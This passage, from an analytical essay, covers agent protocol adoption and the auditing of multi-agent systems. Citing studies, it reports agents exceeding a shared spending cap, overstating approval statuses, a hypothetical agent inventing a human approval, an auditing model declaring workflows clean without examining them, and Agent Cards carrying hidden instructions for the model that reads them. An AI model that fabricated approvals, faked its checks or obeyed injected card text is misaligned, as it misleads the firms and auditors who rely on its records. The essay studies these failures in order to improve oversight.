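Lists like this rarely include the simple protocols that nobody adopted. Suppose 10 of 100 simple protocols and 2 of 20 elaborate ones spread. Both kinds succeed 10% of the time, but a history of only the successful ones would contain five times as many simple protocols as elaborate ones, so simplicity would look decisive.

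The cases also mix several causes together. From the start, Schema.org had a simple design, a reward for publishers and three powerful sponsors. UDDI had powerful sponsors and free registration but little reward. This suggests that the reward mattered, though a single comparison can't prove it.

### Members, downloads and servers

Adoption figures for MCP and A2A count very different things. Membership is the weakest evidence of use, because a company can join the Agentic AI Foundation without running any agents. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation began with fewer than 40 members, so it has grown fast.

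An audit by the website veda.ng in August 2026 compared downloads of the software libraries. *We Have All the Cards*, a security study by Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), looked for public Agent Cards on 36.1 million internet domains. Together with Afsar's count of the MCP registry, they give this picture:

| What the figure counts | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the Python library in 30 days | 328 million | 14 million |
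| Public servers or agents | 24,135 registered servers | 310 Agent Cards |
| Exchanges between different firms | no total in these studies | no total in these studies |

The downloads overstate how many developers chose either protocol. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, and some AI companies' software installs the MCP library as a dependency. The audit also counted only 803 downloads of an A2A package for JavaScript, but notes that developers may be using packages with other names.

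The 310 Agent Cards amount to about one for every 116,000 domains. Meusel and colleagues found schema.org markup on 29,413 sites in a 2012 crawl, about a year after schema.org launched, while A2A was already more than a year old when researchers searched for the cards. The crawls covered different parts of the Web, but the gap is very large. An Agent Card is also harder to publish than markup, because it requires a working agent and a company willing to let strangers' agents use that agent.

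The veda.ng audit found no Agent Cards on 28 large consumer and business sites, but between 12 and 14 of them had an llms.txt file, a plain text file of instructions for language models on how to read the site. No major AI company formally backs llms.txt, whereas Google created A2A. Large sites will evidently publish something for machines if doing so takes little work and carries little risk.

Another directory, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists more cards. It found them at 421 companies that offer programming interfaces and graded 258 as conforming to A2A 1.0. The page says most published cards "are not actually A2A", although 61% pass by its own count. It also fails some cards for using the field `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 requires, so some of the failed cards may be correct.

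None of these figures shows agents from different firms working together. A2A Protocol says A2A is in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gives no traffic figures. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* documents a case inside a single firm, the cloud data company Eon, which put three specialist agents from its own assistant behind A2A. Eon's engineers would choose A2A again, but they controlled both ends of every exchange and could settle any misunderstanding among themselves. Private systems like Eon's don't appear in a search of public domains, so A2A may be much more widely used than the 310 cards suggest.

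In November 2026, PPC Land published a more specific figure: 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. The figure appears in an image caption in Rijo's (2026) explainer, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. The caption doesn't name the firms or define "use", and the figure's origin is unclear, so it is not good evidence of either high or low adoption.

### Half of a random sample starts

Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the official MCP registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of 46% in 39 days. But UDDI's registries also grew while more and more of their entries stopped working, so Afsar tried to start 400 MCP servers, drawn at random from those that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, the main distributor of JavaScript packages. Such servers make up about 30% of the MCP registry.

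| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or answer | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed a password or key | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Even if all 53 servers that needed credentials work, the total is 62%, well short of 80%. Afsar tried each server once and didn't repair anything, so a few of the failures may have been temporary. The result is still much better than the 17% of entries that Al-Masri and Mahmoud found to be valid in web service registries. However, the web service registries had had years to decay, while the oldest records in the MCP registry date from September 2025.

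Servers that run on the Web seem no more reliable. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried 179 addresses, mostly from the commercial directory Smithery, and 76 accepted a connection. It found only 29 remote addresses in the official registry, where Afsar later counted more than 13,000, so its results may not describe the current registry. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 working servers were unreachable about three days later. Many of them were temporary installations on shared hosting services.

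Among the servers that did start in Afsar's sample, none of the 2,766 tools had a serious schema error, perhaps because software libraries generate the schemas automatically. The optional safety annotations were all or nothing, with 72 servers annotating every tool and 122 annotating none. This is roughly what we would expect from the history, since a client can enforce a rule about structure, but nobody has to supply extra information about what a tool does.

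Afsar also compared the wording of the tool descriptions and found no near-duplicates between servers. Schema.org's users often copied its examples, which helped spread the same terms. MCP developers don't seem to be converging on common wording in this way, although this comparison would miss tools that do the same job but are described in different words.

There is also no single place to look for a server. *From Docs to Descriptions* compared three unofficial directories and found 862 servers listed in all three and 3,494 listed only in MCP.so. A trade body can keep a much tidier list. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10 with Amazon* describes an advertising registry that gives the company, web domain and role behind each agent. But that registry has only ten entries, few enough for one person to check, so its quality is little evidence of how accurate a registry with 24,000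 entries would be.

### Will a completed sale work like a search snippet?

A shared vocabulary probably has the best chance of spreading next in shopping, because a shopping protocol can bring a shop orders. Search snippets only brought sites more visitors, some of whom might become customers.

Google's *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* gives the example of an agent that buys a kitchen's ingredients from five wholesalers. If each wholesaler has its own checkout, a developer has to build five connections. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) instead divides a purchase into standard parts, with fixed schemas for the requests and replies. Each wholesaler describes its service at a standard location on its own domain, and the same schemas work over MCP, A2A or an ordinary web interface. The schemas add some of the trade vocabulary that MCP and A2A leave out.

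In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced a different protocol for agents' purchases, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Shops may therefore have to support rival vocabularies, as webmasters did before schema.org, unless their e-commerce software handles both protocols for them.

Payment companies have defined narrower vocabularies for who is paying and how much they may spend. Petrova and colleagues describe Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which ties card credentials to a particular agent and lets Visa's network enforce limits on spending and types of merchant. Mastercard's Agent Pay concentrates on subscriptions and small recurring payments. If the clinic gave its agent a limit of $900, Visa's network could refuse a $1,200 charge for a treadmill without needing a definition of "treadmill", but it couldn't detect that the treadmill would arrive two days after the fitter.

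The earlier model of publishing markup applies here with one change. Suppose a shop pays $5,000 to support a shopping protocol, and one popular assistant then brings it 200 orders with a profit of $30 each. If a share *d* of those customers would have bought from the shop anyway, the protocol pays for itself only if

200 × $30 × (1 − d) > $5,000

so *d* must be below about 17%. A famous shop might gain nothing, because most of its customers would have come anyway. If its competitors support the protocol, though, customers who use the assistant may no longer find the famous shop, which lowers *d* and gives it a reason to join as well.

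The launches of these protocols don't show how many shops use them. A test of adoption would count the shops that accept orders under each protocol and measure the share of their sales made through agents. Demand from shoppers may still be limited. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people, in which 8% of US adults said they used AI agents and 18% called agents a good idea.

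Some early Agent Cards come from sellers who charge per request. The directory of 421 companies includes Sirenic, which sells data on European companies, and a "contractor agent" whose prices start at $0.001. These sellers have an obvious reason to let unknown agents find them. But the directory lists agents with the most skills near the top, so the first entries may not be typical, and an advertised price doesn't mean anyone has paid it.

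Advertising shows that a large saving doesn't guarantee a common standard. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, estimates that building custom connections for deals with the platforms that sell publishers' ad space takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 under a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Yet the industry has two competing protocols, AAMP and AdCP, and neither is widely used. An official at IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, found that they overlap on 13 functions (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). AdCP launched only in October 2025, so it is early to call either protocol a failure. But a shared standard saves work only if enough companies adopt it, and each company may prefer to wait until the others have chosen.

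### Why the past may be a poor guide

The semantic web's publishers had no readers at first. Several popular AI applications can already use MCP, so a developer who connects a useful tool can benefit the same day. This makes MCP's comparison with OWL-S and WSMO much weaker. The comparison is stronger for A2A, because an agent that accepts work from strangers still needs strangers' agents to send it work. Given the survey's 8%, many businesses would probably find few customers' agents to deal with yet, although developers and companies may use agents much more than the general public.

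Language models also tolerate variation, so the prediction about shared vocabularies could fail. If models translate between shops' terms well enough, agents could do a large share of the world's shopping without a common vocabulary, achieving the semantic web's goal without its method. Translation is riskier for prices, refunds and delivery deadlines, where a mistake costs somebody money, so shops have reason to define those terms even if they describe their products however they like.

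A widely used model may provide a sort of common vocabulary. If the shop's agent and the fitter's agent run on the same model, they are more likely to interpret "delivery date" the same way. They could then cooperate without anyone having written an ontology. However, both may misinterpret the term, and nobody can look up the definition they used.

Finally, agents can write the descriptions themselves. A model can draft an Agent Card in seconds and could also maintain a large ontology, so the labour that made semantic web services fail may no longer be much of an obstacle. If so, the prediction that no single ontology will spread is the one that history supports least. But the model would still need people such as the shop's staff to tell it what they mean.

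When agent descriptions are easy to write, false ones are too. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten ways to manipulate an Agent Card, from hidden instructions for the model that reads it to unsupported claims such as "94.7% accuracy". Since a signature can't expose a false claim, the researchers tried using language models to detect manipulated cards. On 260 artificial test cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks. The best model did better when the researchers inserted attacks into real cards, catching 97.0% and wrongly flagging 1.7% of harmless cards.

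Even that performance would leave a registry with many false alarms. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 cards and 1% are manipulated. The best model would catch 97 of the 100 manipulated cards, but would also flag about 168 of the 9,900 good ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged cards would be harmless. Someone would have to pay for a closer review of all 265, or the registry would turn away honest companies.

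## Would shared schemas make multi-agent activity easier to audit?

Screening Agent Cards can expose a false claim before anyone uses the agent. An audit comes later, to establish what the agents did and whether the rules permitted it. Shared schemas would make some of this easier, because every firm's records would have the same fields. But two firms can mean different things by the same field, and either can enter false information.

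### What an auditor needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a company's customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The auditor has to rely on the *audit record*, the stored evidence from which an outsider reconstructs what happened. Nian and colleagues set five requirements:

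| Requirement | What the auditor must establish | How the record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | what the agents did | it lists a database query but not what the query returned |
| Coverage of the whole run | the circumstances | it omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked |
| Checkable policies | whether anyone broke a rule | it has no field for approval |
| Attributable responsibility | who caused the action | it names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
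| Intact evidence | whether the record is genuine | the operator can edit it without leaving a trace |

A record can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a log that lists every tool call without its inputs covers all the actions, but nobody could reconstruct them from it. Nian and colleagues also define four levels of protection for evidence. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log only allows additions. At the third, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the firm that kept it.

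Auditors especially need a record of the whole run when several agents share a limit. In *EAIR* (2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues simulated a customer service department in which five agents could each pay small amounts of compensation, up to a combined $40 per customer per quarter. The agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, each payment was within the paying agent's own limit, so an auditor with only one agent's log would have found nothing wrong.

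Auditors can check the five requirements from messages and events, much as Singh's observers do with commitments. They don't need to know what an agent believed, which was the obstacle Wooldridge ran into with the earlier agent languages. Nian and colleagues limit the policy requirement to rules that a program can check, such as requiring a user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. A rule is *decidable* if the audit record alone settles whether the agents followed it. "Don't disclose anything that could identify the customer" is outside their framework, because checking it means interpreting the email.

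The framework is still largely a proposal. Nian and colleagues tested separate pieces of it with tools they built, but they haven't audited a single working system against all five requirements.

### Why one missing field matters

Their Proposition 1 concerns records that lack something a rule needs. Let F be the set of fields the rule needs, and R the set of fields that the record preserves about the relevant steps. Then, for any field f:

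`f ∈ F and f ∉ R ⇒ the rule is undecidable`

The proof takes a few lines, because Nian and colleagues define a decidable rule as one whose needed fields are all in the record. They acknowledge that the result isn't deep, but in practice it means that if a log has no approval field, recording ten times as many events won't help anyone check a rule about approvals.

An auditor usually can't reconstruct missing records later. Nian and colleagues report some success at identifying which agent wrote a passage by using statistical signals that software had hidden in the text. But no analysis can recover an approval that left no trace, and signing an old log can't show that nobody altered it before it was signed.

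### A €1,400 treadmill

Suppose a clinic's agent asks a purchasing service to buy a treadmill. The purchasing service's agent orders one from a shop, and the shop's agent charges the clinic €1,400. The three firms have agreed on a rule that payments above €1,000 need prior human approval by the payer:

`amount > €1,000 ⇒ a person at the paying firm approved the payment before it was made`

An auditor later collects all three firms' records. The shop's record gives the amount and the time of payment. The clinic's record of the approval might take any of three forms:

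| Clinic's record | What happened at the clinic | Auditor's finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no approval field | unknown | undecidable | a schema that requires the field |
| `"approved": true` | software reserved the money in the budget | rule followed, which is wrong | a shared definition of "approved" |
| `"approvedBy": "M. Weber"` | the agent entered the name, but Weber never saw the order | rule followed, which is wrong | evidence that doesn't come from the agent |

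With no approval field, the auditor can't tell whether someone approved the payment by phone or nobody did. A shared schema fixes this by requiring every firm to record whether a person approved the payment, who it was, and when. It has to allow "nobody" as an answer, which proves a violation, because a blank could mean that someone approved the payment but the firm didn't record it. The schema also needs a common order number. Otherwise the auditor may be unable to match an approval in the clinic's record to a payment in the shop's.

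The approval has to appear in only one of the three records, since every entry about the relevant steps counts under Proposition 1. But the firms would still have to combine their records. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties can reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the evidence.

Taken literally, the proposition is too strict about small payments. If the treadmill had cost €800, the amount alone would show that the clinic followed the rule, even without an approval field. A sensible checker would require the field only for payments above €1,000. It would also add up payments with the same order number, so that an agent couldn't avoid the rule by paying €700 twice.

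The second form of the record causes a different mistake. The clinic's budget software sets `"approved": true` as soon as it has reserved the money. Staff at the purchasing service use "approved" only when a person has signed off, so their agent interprets the field that way and places the order. An auditor who interprets it the same way will conclude that a person approved the payment. This is arguably worse than having no field, because an auditor who finds no field at least knows to ask. As with "delivery date", the remedy is to define separate terms, perhaps `humanSignOff` and `budgetReserved`.

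Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proposes that a human expert first write the definitions as an ontology of the field, from which a language model derives the agents' roles and the rules. The agents can only propose actions. A central program checks each proposal against the rules and records its decision in a ledger from which nothing can be deleted. Suppose two agents share a $100,000 budget, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Because the program receives both proposals, it will refuse whichever comes second.

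Sterling proves that the agents in this design can't break a rule as written. The proof doesn't cover badly written rules or information entered incorrectly from outside. If the expert had defined "approved" as "budget reserved", the system would enforce that definition perfectly, and the ledger would show valid approvals even for payments that no person had seen.

In the third form of the record, the firms agree on what approval means, but the clinic's agent invents an approval. The entry has the right fields and types, so neither a better schema nor a better definition would expose it. A logging standard or legal duty that made the field compulsory might encourage such entries, since the agent could no longer complete the order without a name. The auditor needs evidence from another source. The clinic could have Weber approve payments with a digital signature that the agent cannot produce,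 or the auditor could ask Weber.

### Do approval fields prevent false approvals?

Another simulated workflow in *EAIR* shows how an approval can appear without anyone lying. In a meeting, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. Agents then summarize the meeting, update the customer database and email the customer. In one run, the first summary left out that the support was only the manager's own inclination, the database listed the discount as reviewed, and the final email described it as approved.

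The final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval in 38 of 150 runs. The committee's decision was most often first misrecorded in the database's status field, which offered only four values. Presumably none of the four fitted "one manager is in favour" very well, so the agent had to pick one that was too strong or too weak. In 50 runs the database and a later summary disagreed. The agent that merged them chose the version closer to a firm commitment 41 times and never pointed out the contradiction.

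Ma and colleagues tried several changes to the workflow, with 30 runs of each:

| Version of the workflow | Runs with a false status in the final email |
|---|---|
| original | 9 |
| extra fields for the approver | 12 |
| agents must contact the approver | 7 |
| no time pressure | 5 |
| looser rule for merging records | 5 |

The version with extra approver fields had the most false statuses, although a difference of three runs in 30 could easily be due to chance. Agents also contacted the approver least often in that version. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a completed approval field as evidence that someone has done the review. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed schema produces a more accurate record.

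### How PatchBoard controls what agents write

Another approach is to put ordinary code between the agents and the record. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, replace conversation between agents with edits to a shared JSON document:

1. A language model called the Architect reads the task. It writes a schema for the document, a list of worker agents, and rules for when each one runs. It also sets which parts of the document each worker may read or change.
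2. A worker receives a short extract of the document and proposes an edit.
3. A program called the kernel, which doesn't use a language model, tries the edit on a copy.
4. If the edit passes every check, the kernel applies it to the real document. If not, the document stays as it was.

Workers write their edits in JSON Patch, a standard notation for changes to JSON data. In the treadmill case, an edit might be:

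```
[ { "op": "replace",
    "path": "/orders/17/status",
    "value": "approved" } ]
```

The kernel accepts it only if five conditions hold:

`correct syntax ∧ permitted path ∧ edit can be applied ∧ result fits the schema ∧ result keeps the task's fixed rules`

If only the approvals worker may change an order's status, the kernel will reject this edit from the purchasing worker. By default, no worker can delete anything.

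The kernel logs every proposal. For an accepted edit, it records the worker, the event that triggered the work, the edit itself, and hashes of the extract the worker saw and of the resulting document. For a rejected edit, it records the reason. An auditor can therefore rebuild each accepted version without running the models again. The log meets the requirement for recoverable actions well and identifies who wrote each entry. But the design doesn't include signatures, so an outsider has to trust whoever runs the kernel not to rewrite the log.

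Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it on the dining table. They compared it with systems built on two existing frameworks, LangGraph and Flock. Each system played 126 games five times, which makes 630 episodes, with the same model (Qwen-plus) and a limit of 20 steps:

| | PatchBoard | Flock | LangGraph |
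|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes solved | 533 (84.6%) | 388 (61.6%) | 194 (30.8%) |
| Tokens per solved episode | 45,500 | 64,200 | 368,300 |
| Tokens per episode, solved or not | about 38,500 | about 39,500 | about 113,400 |

PatchBoard and Flock used almost the same number of tokens per episode, so PatchBoard's lower token use per success, shown in the last row, comes almost entirely from solving more episodes. The structure itself added few tokens. In one typical run of 40,300 tokens, the Architect used 2,800, and the extracts, schema fragments and patch instructions added 600. However, Zhang and colleagues configured LangGraph and Flock themselves, and another team might have got better results from either system.

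The researchers also removed parts of PatchBoard one at a time. Success fell most when they removed the patch and schema interface or the short extracts. Without the interface, the number of tokens per solved episode more than doubled. Workers did best with the smallest extracts tested, about 1,000 characters. Two simpler systems, in which agents shared a document without PatchBoard's controls, solved fewer episodes, even when the document was structured JSON.

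Schemas that the Architect wrote for each task worked better than a fixed schema. This is awkward for shared schemas, because an auditor who handles many firms' records would want them in the same format. Purchase records could perhaps have a few fixed fields for amounts and approvals, with the rest chosen for each task.

The ALFWorld results suggest that agents can keep a checked, structured record without becoming less effective, but they don't show that the record would help an auditor reach better verdicts. The experiments didn't include any audits. They measured how often agents completed tasks such as putting an apple on a table. A system could succeed at these tasks without leaving a usable record, or fail every one while documenting each failure perfectly.

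### Valid entries with false content

A second experiment is closer to what an auditor needs. Zhang and colleagues introduced 200 faults of each of several types into PatchBoard and the two simpler shared-document systems. The first four rows show how often the fault got into the shared record, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the system stopped agents that were going round in circles:

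| Fault | Plain shared document | Structured JSON document | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Endless loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

Structure without enforcement kept out most malformed entries but let through about half of the unauthorized ones. PatchBoard blocked both because its kernel checks for these faults. But it still accepted 43% of false claims, because a false claim can fit the schema as well as a true one. For example, if an agent with permission to record approvals falsely enters Weber's name, the entry passes the kernel's checks.

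Zhang and colleagues then tested the systems on 240 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on combining facts from several passages, and counted how often each system made claims that the passages didn't support. PatchBoard, Flock and LangGraph answered about equally well, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. PatchBoard's advantage in the household tasks therefore didn't carry over to checking facts. Zhang and colleagues present this as a limit of the method and warn users not to mistake a valid entry for a correct one.

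PatchBoard also depends on a single kernel that controls the only official copy of the document. The clinic, the purchasing service and the shop would have to let one of them, or an outside company, run the kernel. If each firm ran its own, the auditor would again have three records to reconcile.

### Who was responsible?

Even a complete and truthful record may not show who was at fault. Nian and colleagues describe a program called Aegis that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against policy and signs a record of each one, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But Aegis is more reliable at identifying the agent that made a call than at identifying the chain of agents and people who asked for it. If the purchasing service's agent pays for the treadmill, the record might not show that the request came from the clinic.

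Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, deal with this by adding fields to every message. Each message names its author, the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it is supposed to have, and the author signs all of it. An auditor can then follow the references back from a harmful outcome. The system also reruns the events with certain messages changed, to find out whether the harm would still have happened. It grades responsibility with the formula

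ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is a minimal set of messages that would have had to change to prevent the harm, and W is any other messages the analysis has to hold fixed. Suppose the clinic's agent and the purchasing service's agent both order the bank to pay, and either order would have been enough. Changing only one order would not prevent the payment, so X contains both, W is empty, and each agent's grade is ½. An agent is at fault only if it also broke a duty that the firms had registered beforehand. A shop that correctly processes an order is therefore not at fault, even though it is involved in the payment.

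Du and Chen tested this by deliberately adding faults to a team of agents that solves school mathematics problems. They measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the true one, so lower scores are better. Audita scored 0.159, the best rival method 0.223, and a language model that read the log 0.589. But the "true" division depends on the same registered duties that Audita uses. When Du and Chen removed the duties from Audita, its score worsened to 0.408, no better than a simpler method that changes one message at a time.

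Audita had no such advantage on ordinary logs. On 184 recorded failures that nobody could rerun, it identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models that read the log in different ways. Its advantage evidently depends on rerunning the events. An outside auditor could rarely do that with three firms' agents, particularly if they run on commercial models that give different answers each time, so the results on ordinary logs are probably the better guide for a purchase like the treadmill.

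Signatures made a clearer difference. Du and Chen inserted forged messages into a signed record and into an unsigned copy. The forgeries in the unsigned copy got an innocent agent blamed in all 450 tests. The system rejected every forgery in the signed record, and its verdict didn't change. When someone deleted messages, it reported a range of possible responsibility and flagged what was missing.

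If the clinic's agent signs a false message saying that Weber approved the payment, the message still passes every check. If Weber then denies approving it, the signature becomes useful because the clinic can't claim that someone else wrote the message. Agents may also exchange information that a schema doesn't capture. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel, part of the responsibility no longer showed up in the audit.

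### Can models audit ordinary prose?

Shared schemas may be unnecessary for audits if language models can interpret free text. An auditor could give a model everything the agents wrote and ask what went wrong. *EAIR* provides some of the best evidence for this. Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent 100 workflow records, 44 of which contained a failure they had set up in advance. With a short free-text prompt and no special tools, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a problem in all 44 of those records.

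A language model can also catch violations that a fixed check misses. In another of the workflows, agents revealed confidential information to people who weren't entitled to it. A search for the exact confidential strings found this in 32 of 90 runs, while a language model found it in 70. The agents had often paraphrased the information, for example by describing a secret forecast as "18% unfavorable variance". The count of 70 relies on the model's judgement, but an independent search for telltale phrases found 64 of those 70 runs.

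Auditing agents can also work with records that weren't designed for them. Ma and colleagues ran their auditing agent on 100 logs from seven other agent systems, and 64 of those logs were plain text. It reported a problem in 29 logs, each time with quotations that matched the log. They didn't compare these findings with known answers, so the test doesn't show how many problems the agent missed. All 100 logs also had at least one step that didn't identify the recipient. A model can guess who received a message, but that guess would be weak evidence in a dispute between firms.

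Free-text findings are also harder for others to check. With the short prompt, only 42 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 87 findings had evidence that a program could trace to the right place in the record. When the same model had to follow a fixed report format and had tools for searching the record, 80 of its 81 findings did. It found all 44 planted failures either way, so in this test the format and tools did little for detection but made the findings much easier to verify.

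An auditor can follow the required report format and still miss most of the failures. Grok 4.20 Reasoning followed the format in 97 of 100 reports but found only 18 of the 44 planted failures. Ma and colleagues found in its tool-use log that it had requested parts of the record, waited less than a second, and declared the workflow clean before the results arrived. They could detect the skipped work only because they had a record of the auditor's actions as well as its reports.

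Language models may also assign blame when nobody is at fault. In Du and Chen's simulated no-fault accidents, the models blamed someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The largest model they used was Qwen2.5-72B, which is now old, so current models may do better.

None of these studies tests the same auditor on the same events both as structured records and as free text. *EAIR* changes the format of the auditor's report but not of the logs, which already number each step and separate messages from tool calls. The closest comparison is a test in which Ma and colleagues gave the auditor a map of which agents, tools and documents had interacted, and when. The auditor found all 44 planted failures with or without the map, but with it used 22% fewer input tokens and finished 26% faster. On this evidence, structure saves an auditor time, at least when the log already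 contains the necessary facts.

A direct comparison would also have to avoid penalizing free text for the mistakes of the software that reads it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) compared structured and free-form bargaining between agents. The agents reached a deal in every trial with structured messages. One model at first seemed to do much worse with free text, but the researchers' program had failed to recognize some of the deals. After they corrected for this, the model's success rate was about 97%.

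## Who would keep audit records that mainly help others?

If the purchasing service in the treadmill case kept a full record of who approved each payment, the clinic could use it to get its money back, and a regulator could use it to find out whether the same thing was happening to other clinics. The service would have to pay for the software and storage and protect the personal data in the record, and the record might be used as evidence in a claim against the service.

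Suppose the record costs the service €2,000 a year and saves it €1,500 in debugging. There is a 10% chance each year that the record proves a mistake for which the service must pay €10,000. Without the record, nobody could prove the mistake. The service's expected gain is

€1,500 − €2,000 − 0.1 × €10,000 = −€1,500

so it keeps no record. But if being able to check the service's work is worth €4,000 a year to its customers and others, the record would be worth €3,500 to everyone together (€1,500 + €4,000 − €2,000). The compensation drops out of this sum because it only moves money from the service to a customer. Schema.org's publishers also had to recover the cost of their markup, but a clinic that published its address wasn't helping anyone to sue it.

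### What firms log for themselves

Firms have their own reasons to keep logs. Anthropic tells developers who run agents that they need to see which tools the agents called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred. A firm can also use a log to settle a dispute in its favour, and an insurer might ask for one before covering an agent's mistakes. A firm that trusts its agents could offer its records to attract customers, who might then distrust competitors that refuse to do the same. This works only if customers ask for records and can recognize a useful one.

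Logs kept for debugging are less useful to an auditor. A developer looking for a slow step can work from a sample of requests, and busy services often keep only a sample. If the clinic, the purchasing service and the shop each kept a random tenth of their detailed records, the chance that all three had kept the treadmill order would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

These logs may not record approvals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running and who had approved it. According to the paper, in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

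Fuller logs also increase the privacy risk, since an agent's messages may contain a patient's details. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, leaves out the model's reasoning. It cites privacy and intellectual property, and adds that a model provider's contract may forbid customers to log the reasoning. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a log should include the reasoning because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. In the treadmill case, the reasoning would matter less than evidence that Weber saw the order.

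### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software records its own operation. Its *semantic conventions* are agreed names for the fields in these records. A *span* records one operation, such as a tool call, and a *trace* groups the spans that follow from one request. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the payment for the treadmill might appear as:

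```
invoke_agent purchasing
    gen_ai.agent.id = "agent-12"
    gen_ai.agent.version = "2.1"
  execute_tool pay
    gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = { "amount": 1400, "currency": "EUR" }
```

An auditor could learn from this which version of which agent made the payment, but not who had asked it to. In April 2026 the contributor Krishnachaitanyakc proposed a field for part of this in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*. Its value would be `agent` when another agent had delegated the work and `direct` in all other cases. The field wouldn't identify the other agent, and `direct` would cover scheduled jobs as well as requests from people. The treadmill audit also depended on a field for whether a person approved a tool call or a policy allowed it. The conventions have no such field, as the AI company TinyFish points out.

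Nested spans can't fill this gap. Suppose Weber asks the clinic's agent to equip a treatment room, and a colleague asks the same agent to restock the gym. The agent's order for a treadmill fails, and it tries again the next morning in a new trace. The log shows that the agent bought a treadmill, but not which request it was for.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves the general point that if no field records which delegation an action belongs to, different assignments of actions to delegations can produce identical logs. The paper's short example doesn't work, because the two assignments it compares are the same, but the result holds. Like Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields, the result follows almost directly from its assumptions.

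Mishra and Sharad argue that the obvious remedy, attaching an identifier for the delegation to every action, isn't enough. Firms would also have to agree on who may create an identifier, how one delegation descends from another, and what a blank means. Both work for Splunk and its owner Cisco, which sell log analysis, but the blank approval field in the treadmill audit raised the same question about blanks.

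The conventions are also still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the fields for generative AI, and one replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises against switching software that uses version 1.36 or earlier by default, so two firms can follow its advice and still produce different fields. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August and that the conventions were still marked "Development".

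Companies are adopting OpenTelemetry's conventions anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic added an export of OpenTelemetry traces to its Claude Platform as a public beta, which Smith (2026) describes in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. Salesforce offers a similar beta for its agents. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, follows the conventions only in part, and the monitoring company Honeycomb explains how to rename some of its fields. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, also has to allow for rival conventions. Its *Observability in Agentic Networking* names OpenInference, which is older than OpenTelemetry's conventions, and OpenLLMetry, which extends them.

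Even a field with an agreed name can have two meanings. Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that token counts from different providers aren't comparable until they are converted. Providers differ, for example, on whether the input count includes text the model reads from a cache. For a request of 1,000 tokens with 800 in the cache, one provider might report 1,000 and another 200. Developers have good reason to sort this out because it affects their bills, but they have much less reason to agree on what "approved" means.

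### W3C PROV and delegation

W3C had already standardized a way to record delegation in 2013. PROV is a vocabulary for the history of data, and one of its official forms is an OWL ontology, so it comes directly from the semantic web. It has three core classes: entities (such as an invoice), activities (such as a payment) and agents, which can be people or software. In PROV's notation, the treadmill purchase might be:

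```
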